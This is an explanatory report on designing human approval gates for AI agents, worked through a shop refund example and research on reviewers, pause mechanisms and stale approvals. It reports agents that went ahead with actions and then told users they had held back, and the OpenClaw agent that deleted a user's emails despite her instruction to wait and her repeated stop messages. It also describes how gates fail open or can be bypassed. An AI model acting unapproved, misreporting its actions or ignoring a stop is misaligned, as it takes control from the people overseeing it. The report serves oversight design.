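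Reinforcement learning can directly train an agent to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 test tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about when to ask.

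This reward may encourage too many questions. Even without the bonus, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Every task also contained gaps, so the model never practised on one that needed no questions. The refund desk could instead base the reward on its own costs, subtracting 3 points for each approval request and 60 for each wrong refund. The best policy under that reward is to ask when the agent is less than 95% sure that a refund is right, provided the training cases include plenty of easy refunds and the shop knows the right answer to each case.

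The mix of training cases also matters in mathematics. Shi and colleagues found that making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored a model's willingness to decline such problems, with little loss of accuracy on answerable ones.

Other methods aim to make each question more useful. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small model learned which missing information affects a software task and which questions users can realistically answer. It matched GPT-5's results with 41% fewer questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that simulates how much an answer would improve its next action and weighs this against the burden of asking. The agent also considers whether the user could correct a mistake afterwards. It completed more tasks than the alternatives in the study and asked fewer questions. Both methods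 deal with missing facts, but the same trade-off applies to approval, and at the refund desk mistakes often can't be corrected afterwards.

### What developers tell their models

Some of the guidance that AI companies publish for their models concerns when to pause. OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version adds a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop the model, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also explains how models should use earlier conversations and memories to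 work out what a person wants.

In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new versions similar in practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

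Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that people can reverse later. It also advises special caution about destructive actions, because the moment before one is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

This advice fits the cost rule, but a general document cannot supply the shop's own costs.

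### The model's judgment or an outside gate

For actions the shop can describe in advance, the gate is safer. On a typical day, 200 refunds have recalibrated estimates below 95%, and about 34 of them are wrong. If the gate escalates all 200 and the clerks catch every mistake, the reviews cost $600. If the agent decides for itself and asks about a random half of them, the shop saves $300 on reviews but loses $1,020 on 17 wrong refunds.

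A gate also prevents an agent from acting first and finding the problem later, as the models that cancelled the flight did. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped, Liu and colleagues' agents went ahead and then told the user they had held back. A shop that relied on the agent's report would miss these cases. The gate serves the same purpose as Carey's hard-coded shutdown and has the same weakness if the agent can get around it.

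The gate can compare an estimate with a threshold, but it may not have the information to detect that the agent has misread the returns policy or overlooked a second kettle in the order.

The agent's judgment is therefore most useful as an addition to the gate. The shop can let the agent escalate any refund that looks doubtful, even one the gate would let through, but never let it release a refund the gate is holding. If the agent fails to ask, the shop is no worse off than with the gate alone. If it asks too often, it wastes the clerks' time, and the shop can measure how much by recording the agent's extra requests separately. These requests are worth the clerks' time if at least one in 20 stops a wrong refund.

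## Preparing the recommendation

When the gate holds a refund, a clerk has about four minutes to decide, using only the approval request and what she looks up herself. Nobody can absorb everything the agent has observed in that time, so the shop has to choose what goes into the request.

### Effects instead of commands

Many agents ask for approval by showing the command they are about to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files. In 31 of them, part of the cause was an approval prompt that gave the user too little information to judge the action. People chose to publish these complaints, so they don't show how often prompts mislead users.

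In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it, so the user had to read code to learn that it would change one word. The user could also choose to approve the editing command and not be asked about it again, which would have covered much more than this file. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

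Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area and lists the files the agent modified, deleted or renamed. The changes become permanent only when the user accepts them. The agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks with hidden damage, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions.

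This works only for effects that the software can hold back. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks for approval before allowing that kind of access. The shop can't try out a payment either, but ordinary code can calculate beforehand who will get how much, on which card, and what emails will go out.

### What a request should contain

1. **The exact action.** This includes side effects such as a confirmation email. The gate should copy the details from the tool call it is holding, so that the clerk approves what will actually run and not the agent's description of it.
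2. **The effect in plain words.** The clerk should not need to know the tool's codes.
3. **Why a person has to decide.** Either a standing rule requires approval or the trust estimate is too low. If it is too low, the clerk needs to know what the doubt is about.
4. **The evidence, with sources.** Each fact should link to the photograph or record it came from. If the agent inferred something, the request should mark it as an inference.
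5. **What speaks against the action.** This includes anything the agent looked for and couldn't find.
6. **Alternatives.** Each needs its own cost.
7. **Whether the shop can undo it.**
8. **When an answer is needed, and why.** Without a reason, every request looks equally urgent. An approval may also need an expiry time, because the facts can change before the payment runs.
9. **What "yes" and "no" will each do.** A refusal also has consequences, since somebody still has to reply to the customer.

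Suppose a customer wants $400 back for a coffee machine with a cracked water tank. The amount is under the shop's $500 limit, but the trust estimate is only 80%. A poor request might look like this:

> I've reviewed this claim and I'm confident it meets our damage policy. I'm ready to run `issue_refund(order=88213, amount=40000, dest=pm_7Qx2, notify=true)`. Shall I go ahead, or would you rather wait for another photo?

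The amount is in cents, and the clerk can't tell whether "pm_7Qx2" is the card that paid. She may not realise that "notify=true" sends the customer an email. The agent says it is confident when the estimate is well below the threshold, and it doesn't explain what another photo would settle. A "yes" from her could mean either option.

A better request for the same refund would be:

| Field | What the clerk reads |
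|---|---|
| Action | Refund $400.00 for order 88213 to the card ending 4417, which paid for the order, and email a confirmation |
| Effect | The customer gets the full price back and keeps the machine |
| Why you are deciding | The trust estimate is 80% and the threshold is 95%. The machine in the photo may not be the one we sold |
| Evidence for | The photo shows a cracked tank. The order record shows delivery 12 days ago, within the 30-day limit |
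| Evidence against | The photo doesn't show the serial number. The courier recorded no damage to the box |
| Alternatives | Ask for a photo of the serial number (about a day), or send a new tank ($35) |
| Can we undo it? | Only if the customer agrees to pay the money back |
| Answer needed by | 5 p.m. tomorrow, because we promise customers a reply within two days |
| If you approve | The payment and the email go out at once |
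| If you refuse | We pay nothing, and a clerk writes to the customer |
| Question | Do you approve this $400 refund? |

The clerk can now see that one more photograph might settle the matter. But the second request takes longer to read, and a clerk who gets dozens of them will start to skim. The screen could show the action, the doubt and the evidence against it first, and the rest after a click.

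### Wording the question

Pochampally also tested what happens after an agent asks. Whenever one of eight models ended a task with a question to the user, a script replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." Pochampally sorted these 227 cases by type of question before looking at the outcomes.

| Type of question | Agent acted after the "yes" |
|---|---|
| Simple request for permission | 97.5% (117 of 120) |
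| Permission mixed with a request for information | 75.0% |
| Choice between alternatives | 65.0% |
| Question about timing | 33.3% |

The agent didn't act in 45 cases. It asked for information in 20, repeated its request in 14 and refused in 2, and the other 9 ended in some other way. Most of these delays happened because the agent asked a question that "yes" couldn't answer, not because it ignored the user.

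The cases where the agent acted on an unclear answer may be more worrying. If it asks whether to pay now or wait for a photo, and then pays because the clerk wrote "yes", she may have approved a payment she didn't intend. The test can't show how often this would happen, because the scripted reply explicitly told the agent to go ahead.

An approval request should cover one decision about one fully specified action. If the agent still needs a fact, it should ask for that first and then prepare a new proposal. The description of the action should include its timing ("refund $400 today"), and each alternative should have its own button with a label such as "Send a $35 tank".

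Reviewers also want to change proposals. In a separate test, Pochampally had scripts refuse the action or approve a modified version of it. No model took a refused action in 268 runs. On messaging tasks, four of five model families carried out the modified version exactly in all 15 runs, and the fifth did so in 13. Plain approval worked less well, with Claude asking again in 5 of 15 runs and GPT-OSS in 9. A gate avoids this problem because it already holds the exact call and can run it without going back to the model. If the clerk changes the amount to $300, the gate should check the new call against the standing rules before running it.

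### Whether to show a recommendation

A recommendation saves the clerk from working out the case from scratch, and the agent is usually right. But the recommendation can also *anchor* her, pulling her judgement towards the answer she saw first. She might have noticed the missing serial number if the agent hadn't told her that the claim looked valid. An approval protocol has to show her the proposed action at some point, so its designer has to decide whether she should form her own view first.

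Wrong advice can mislead even experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

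Yet a trial that varied the order found no clear benefit from having doctors decide before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a GPT-4 system's opinion either before or after writing their own diagnosis. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the 254 completed cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who saw it second averaged 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

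The AI alone averaged 87% in this trial, so anchoring on its opinion would mostly have helped the doctors. The result applies less to a refund desk, where clerks see the cases that the agent is least sure about. Even in the trial, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after doctors saw the AI's opinion, although they rose in 36%.

Everett and colleagues also found that the system was in turn anchored by the doctor's answer. It was told to analyse each case independently, but when it could see the doctor's answer, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When it went first, its list fully matched doctors' answers to the same cases in only 3%. If the shop wants a second opinion from the agent, it should therefore finalise the agent's proposal before showing the agent the clerk's view.

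People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still be swayed when that advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. Every physician answered first, so the experiment can't show whether more would have given up correct answers if they had seen the AI's answer at the start.

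Having clerks decide first is therefore most worthwhile where errors are expensive. Suppose it adds two minutes, or $1.50, to a review. For an ordinary refund with an 80% estimate, the expected loss without review is $12, so the extra step pays only if clerks catch at least 12.5 percentage points more of the errors. If a wrong $400 refund costs the shop the full $400, the expected loss at the same 80% estimate is $80, and an improvement of about 2 points is enough. The shop could show clerks the evidence first for large refunds and the whole request at once for the others.

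### Reasons and sources

An explanation might help a clerk find the flaw in a proposal, or it might make a bad proposal more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI support, and the other three saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist assessed 20 cases.

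Radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, beating the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points and the group that saw only a diagnosis by 7.2 points. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis), so some of the gain came from better advice. In cases where the format didn't change whether GPT-4 was right, showing the reasoning had no significant advantage.

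Step-by-step reasoning also didn't help radiologists reject bad advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. With the ranked list, they followed the top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Listing alternatives evidently isn't enough to make people doubt the first one, which is a reason to give the evidence against a refund its own field. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise found that showing physicians the AI's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

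Sources can also lead people to accept a wrong recommendation. Chanda and colleagues' study included cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 such cases (92%) when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the AI, so the cases where they saw support may simply have been harder.

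The recommendation should include its sources, because checking them can help the reviewer judge whether it is right. On questions where most of the physicians who checked the sources found that they supported the AI's answer, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the others. If a request relies on a photograph, the clerk needs to open it and check that it shows what the request claims.

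### Showing the agent's steps

The request could also include a record of everything the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its actions as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants found the record long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with day tickets, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed. When the agent paused for approval, some participants wanted to suggest an alternative rather than just accept or reject its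 action.

The second study tried three summaries of the record: a flowchart of the steps, a written account with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | All results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Account with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
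| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because a sensible plan may still contain a badly executed step.

The third study compared the full record plus the checklist with the full record alone. Accuracy was 77.1% with the checklist and 72.9% without it, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. With the checklist, participants who correctly identified a wrong result took 230 seconds instead of 271. But participants who accepted a wrong result were also more confident with the checklist, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it.

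One possible reason is that the checklist followed the agent's account. The researchers wrote it by hand, and a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. At the refund desk, ordinary code should check whatever it can, such as the delivery date and the card, and the request should show which items only the agent has checked. An automatic reviewer could also write the evidence against a refund, so that the agent isn't the only one checking its proposal for faults.

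### A physician approving an AI's plan

Google's g-AMIE system gives physicians a detailed approval request. It interviews a patient by text without giving individual medical advice, and a second model checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it. The system then drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician must authorise the message before it is sent, and can edit the drafts or arrange a follow-up consultation instead. The review screen shows the full conversation beside a note with four parts: what the patient reported, measurable findings, the diagnosis and the plan. Google's researchers interviewed 10 physicians to help design the screen.

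Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested the system on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A group of 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians then judged the results.

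| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automatic grading) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

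Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier study, so this was not a direct comparison. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' work, probably because its notes were longer, and reviewers often shortened them.

The edits were less useful than the reviewers expected. Across all three groups, reviewers thought that about 40% of the sections needed a clinically significant change. But the independent physicians found that edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Reviewers did consistently correct details the system had made up. Some other edits may have served purposes the independent physicians weren't judging, such as billing.

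The acceptance rate was also a poor measure of review quality. Reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the independent physicians approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the scenarios, usually objecting that the notes still needed different edits. In interviews, reviewers said they wanted more ways to respond, including contacting the patient directly. A refund clerk would likewise need a way to ask the customer for the serial number.

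The clinicians in the comparison groups had no training in this unusual way of working, so the study probably underestimates them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) later tested AMIE with real urgent-care patients. A physician supervised each conversation live through a shared screen, so this study doesn't show how well physicians would review a finished plan afterwards.

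## Waiting for the answer

A clerk may be at lunch when a request to approve a refund arrives, or may not open it until the next morning. The refund must stay unpaid until someone answers. When the answer comes, the system has to match it to the right refund and check that paying still makes sense.

### How the gate holds an action

The gate receives each tool call before the payment system does. To hold a call, the system saves the proposed action and whatever the agent needs to resume, and the agent stops running. A message from outside, such as a click on the clerk's screen, starts it again. The agent must not be able to send this message itself.

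*Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example program that the software company Temporal last updated on 21 October 2026, shows the steps. Temporal's software runs *workflows*, programs that can pause for a long time and survive a crash.

1. A user types a request, such as "Delete all test data from the production database".
2. A language model analyses the request and proposes an action.
3. If the action seems risky, the workflow creates an approval request with its own ID and notifies a person.
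4. The workflow waits for a decision. It uses no computing power in the meantime, and its timer survives a crash.
5. The person runs a script with the workflow's ID, the request's ID, a decision and a comment. The script sends these to the workflow as a *signal*.
6. The workflow compares the ID in the signal with the ID of the request it is waiting on, and accepts the decision only if they match.
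7. If the person approved, the action runs. If the person refused, or five minutes have passed without an answer, the workflow ends without acting.

The comparison in step 6 stops a late answer to one request from approving the next one. The example's "execution" step only writes a log message, and its approval command doesn't include the name of the person answering, so a developer building a real system would have to add the action itself and a check of who is answering.

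### Other ways to represent a pause

LangChain's *Interrupts* documents how LangGraph, a library for building agents, pauses them. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* does the same for the company's Agents SDK, a developer toolkit. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. Its version of 28 July 2026 introduced the method described in the protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*. Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

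| System | During the wait | What continues the work | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal's example | The workflow waits with a timer | A signal with the matching request ID | A check on who is answering |
| LangGraph | The saved state waits with no time limit | The program resumes the same thread with the answer | A deadline, and protection against repeated steps |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The run stops and returns a list of pending approvals | The program records each decision and resumes the saved run | A way to match old runs with the right version of the code |
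| MCP | The tool's server returns "input required" and needs to store nothing | The client sends the original request again with the answer | A limit of one use per answer, where that matters |
| A2A | The task enters an "authorization required" state | Someone with authority grants permission | What the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |

Some of these differences can cause errors at the refund desk. When LangGraph resumes, it repeats the whole step that contained the pause. If that step starts by emailing the customer that the shop is looking into her claim, she gets the email again when the clerk answers. A payment made in that step before the pause would also go out twice. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them *idempotent*, so that repeating them has no further effect.

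LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within a step. Suppose a step has a question about a refund and then one about a voucher, but the refund question is skipped when the step runs again. The clerk's "yes" to the refund could then count as a "yes" to the voucher.

With OpenAI's kit, a person can choose to always approve a tool for the rest of a run. A clerk who does this for a $15 refund also approves any larger refund the agent proposes in the same run. The choice still applies if the program saves the run and resumes it later. During a long wait, the shop may update its agent, and the saved run may not work with the new code. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each run and keeping both the old and new versions of the kit installed.

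Under MCP, resuming means retrying the request, so the server has to recognise an answer it has already used. The client could alter the saved state that passes through it, so the specification requires servers to detect tampering wherever the state affects authorization. It also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. Even with these precautions, someone could use the same answer twice before it expires. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* reports that the US National Security Agency warned in May 2026 that MCP does not itself enforce idempotency.

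In A2A, which leaves the most undefined, an agent that needs permission can pause and pass the request up through the agents that gave it the work until it reaches a person. The current draft does not define how far the answer applies, and under it agents should not treat the pause itself as authorization. Permission for one step doesn't extend to later messages in the same task unless the developer or whoever issues the permission has specified that it does.

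### While the request is pending

While it waits, the agent can handle other customers and gather more evidence, such as the courier's record, but it must not do anything that assumes approval. If it finds something that changes the case, it should withdraw the request and submit a new one, because the clerk may already be reading the old one. The system should mark the order as pending. Otherwise, if the customer writes again, a second run of the agent could propose the same refund to a different clerk.

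If the first person doesn't answer, the system should ask someone else who has the authority to decide and is likely to answer soon. The kettle refund could go to a second clerk after 30 minutes and to the shift supervisor after two hours. The system should tell each of them that nobody has reviewed the case yet, and the first answer should close the request for everyone. How soon to ask the next person also depends on the length of the queue.

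Software can now wait almost as long as a company likes for an approval. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* gives a typical wait of minutes for questions sent through MCP, and months or years for approvals in Cloudflare's own workflows. But the facts behind a request may change sooner. If 1% of a shop's pending refunds were settled some other way each hour, 8% of the requests would be out of date after eight hours and 21% after a day. The shop needs one deadline for answering a request and a much shorter one for running the action once approved.

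Silence shouldn't count as a refusal in the shop's records. Model Context Protocol (2025) separates "decline", for a user who says no, from "cancel", for one who dismisses the question without choosing. A clerk who closes the window to take a phone call hasn't judged the refund. If the system recorded this as a "no", the calibration table would show a mistake by the agent even though nobody had found one.

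### If nobody answers

If no one answers by the deadline, the system can drop the action, run it, or pass the request to someone else, and each of these is right for some actions.

| Unanswered request | What the system should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a $20 apology voucher | Drop it | Nobody asked for the voucher, and the customer isn't expecting it |
| Refund $60 for a cracked kettle | Pass it on | Both a wrong payment and a wrong refusal cost more than another review |
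| Pause sales of a kettle that may give electric shocks | Run it | The shop can undo the pause in the morning, but a delay could injure someone |

The costs from the threshold calculation explain the middle row. The kettle refund has an 80% chance of being right. Dropping it would cost $24 on average, because refusing a valid claim costs the shop $30. Paying it without review would cost $12 on average. Passing it to a second clerk the next day would cost $5 if that clerk catches every mistake, with $3 for the review and $2 for the delay. Even if the clerk catches only half, the average cost is $11.

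If there is nobody left to ask, let E be the cost of a wrong action, D the cost of failing to take a right one, and p the trust estimate. Acting costs (1 − p) × E on average and doing nothing costs p × D, so acting is cheaper when

p > E / (E + D)

Suppose pausing sales overnight by mistake would cost $50, while selling a dangerous kettle until morning would cost at least $5,000. The agent should then pause sales if there is at least a 1% chance that the fault is real.

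For the refund, the same formula gives a threshold of 67%, so it favours paying an unanswered claim that is 80% likely to be valid. The shop should still not pay unanswered claims by default. Customers would soon learn that it pays claims nobody reviews, and fraudsters would submit theirs at night, when no reviewer is available. The 80% estimate would then no longer hold, because it came from ordinary claims.

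An agent that acts when nobody replies is using the veto window from Sheridan's scale. A sleeping manager hasn't approved anything, so the agent's authority must come from a standing rule the manager wrote beforehand. The rule should name the exact action and expire after a set time, and the record should show that the action ran under the rule, not that someone approved it.

Deciding whether to warn the 300 people who already own the kettle is harder. One of them could get hurt if the warning is delayed, but the shop can't take back a mistaken warning. Neither waiting nor sending the warning without approval is a good enough default, so the system should phone people until it reaches someone who can decide.

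### Approvals that go out of date

The second check in *Faramesh* runs after the clerk approves, and it matters more the longer a request has waited. Suppose the agent proposes the kettle refund at 10:00.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent proposes $60 to the card that paid. The gate saves the proposal and records that the shop has refunded $0 on this order so far |
| 10 | The agent adds the courier's record to a new version of the request and moves on to other customers |
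| 30 | Nobody has answered, so the system asks a second clerk |
| 40 | The customer phones the shop, and a colleague refunds her $60 by hand |
| 55 | The second clerk opens the request, finds the claim valid and approves it |
| 55, a moment later | The gate checks the order again, finds that the shop has already refunded $60, and cancels the approval |

Without the last check, the customer would get $120 for a $60 kettle. The gate should run that check against the payment company's records, not the shop's database. If the colleague paid through the payment company's website and the database only updates overnight, the database will still show $0 at minute 55.

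*Approved Too Late* (2026), a study of systems that adjust themselves while running, observes that earlier work mostly evaluates whether an action is acceptable when it is checked and doesn't estimate how long the approval remains valid. A refund is easier to handle than many of these cases because the gate can look up the few relevant facts just before paying.

An approval must also apply to one exact action. Under European payment rules, the code that a payer enters must be tied to the amount and recipient shown on the screen, so nobody can use it for a different payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) applies this principle to agents and argues that approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself. A "yes" typed in the agent's chat does not meet this condition, because anyone who can write in the chat can type it.

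*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system in which each approval allows one action to be carried out once. The application lists what the action may change and what must stay the same. The approval becomes invalid if the target, the amount or the relevant state changes. Just before acting, the software marks the approval as used so that it can't authorize a second attempt.

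The shop would have to choose which facts belong on its list, and the card, the price and the amount already refunded clearly do. The customer's phone number doesn't belong there, because including it would make clerks review the same refund again whenever someone corrected a digit.

The clerk's authority can also change before the action runs. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends checking right before it runs that nobody has revoked the authority, that the approval is unused, and that it covers this action. The software should check and act *atomically*, as a single step that nothing can interrupt. If the gate checked the order and then paid a second later, the colleague's refund could still go through in between.

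These checks don't cover the case where the gate sends the payment but loses its connection before the confirmation arrives. The gate then has no record of whether the customer was paid. If it marked the approval as used and stopped, she might never be paid, but a retry might pay her twice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to save an ID for the payment before the first attempt and use the same ID for every retry. The payment company can then recognise a repeat and return the original result. If the company doesn't support this, someone has to check whether the payment went through before trying again.

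### The deleted emails

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Yan's account of the incident, the agent ignored an instruction to confirm before acting. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the number deleted at more than 200.

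Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot shows the agent running one deletion command after another as she tried to intervene. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer hosting it.

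Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass* explains that the model can no longer see the original messages after compaction, although they remain on the disk. Jarmak warns that a summary can easily drop a rule that appeared only once, even if that rule decides whether a destructive action is allowed.

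The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which fits this explanation. It is also the best available account because it comes from the person involved. But CoClaw, a community site about OpenClaw, notes that the product's documentation doesn't establish Yue's exact setup or independently confirm that compaction was the cause.

The lesson holds even if Yue was wrong about compaction, because nothing outside the model blocked the deletions. Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent didn't need delete access. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the loss.

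OpenClaw could already hold commands for a user's approval. According to its documentation, *Exec approvals* (2026), dated 18 January, a command subject to this check ran only if the policy and a list of permitted commands both allowed it and the user gave any required approval. If approval was needed but the approval app was unavailable, OpenClaw refused the command by default. The public accounts don't show how Yue had configured the check, but it evidently didn't stop these commands.

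Yue's attempts to stop the agent had the same weakness as the original instruction, because her messages went to the agent itself. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw had a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", but none of her four messages consisted of that word alone. A person in a panic shouldn't have to remember the right wording, so a stop button should cut off the agent's access to its tools directly.

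The agent later admitted breaking the instruction and wrote a new rule in its memory, according to TechBriefly, but the new rule was no better enforced than the original instruction.

### Testing the gate

The shop should test its gate before it connects the agent to real money. Jarmak recommends testing in a contained environment, such as a copy of the system with a fake payment account, and checking what finally happens to each proposal. A "refund refused" message on a clerk's screen doesn't prove the refund was stopped, because some approval steps only record the answer while the action runs anyway.

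| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A clerk refuses a refund, and the agent tries again through another tool or with a smaller amount | No money leaves without a new approval |
| The agent changes the card after a clerk approves | The old approval no longer works |
| A clerk changes the amount from $60 to $600 | The gate checks the new amount against the rules and the price of the order |
| Someone sends the same approval twice | The shop pays once |
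| A clerk approves after the deadline | Nothing runs |
| The agent writes "the clerk approved this" | Nothing runs |
| The program that checks the rules crashes | All payments stop |
| The gate restarts while a request is pending | The request is still there, and nothing has run |

Whether an edited action needs new approval depends on what changed and who changed it. If the agent changes the amount or the card, a clerk must review the action again. If the clerk makes the change, the gate only has to reapply the standing rules and send anything beyond her authority to the manager. Under Jarmak's criterion, an edit needs new approval if it alters what the original approval authorized, so correcting a comma in the confirmation email does not.

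Developers can easily overlook this check. In one LangChain example, an agent asks before sending an email, and the reviewer can change the recipient, subject and text while approving. The code then sends the edited email immediately. A shop that copied this pattern for refunds would have to add a check between the edit and the payment.

The crash test matters because a gate can *fail open*, meaning it stops blocking actions when something it depends on breaks. Two of Jarmak's own systems had this fault. In one, missing components let scripts bypass a queue that was supposed to wait for a person. In the other, a missing program disabled a check that was meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug.

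Repeating one test many times would not have found either fault. The shop will learn more by trying a refused refund once through every route to the payment system, including old scripts and staff accounts, and then again with each part of the gate switched off.

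## How well people review what they approve

An approval gate can hold a refund until a clerk answers, but it can't ensure a good answer. Whether the review is worth its $3 cost depends on the catch rate, the share of bad requests that reviewers stop, and the largest measurement of that rate so far is discouraging.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people answer permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

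Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer let through. If they had checked everything it allowed with the same attentiveness, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

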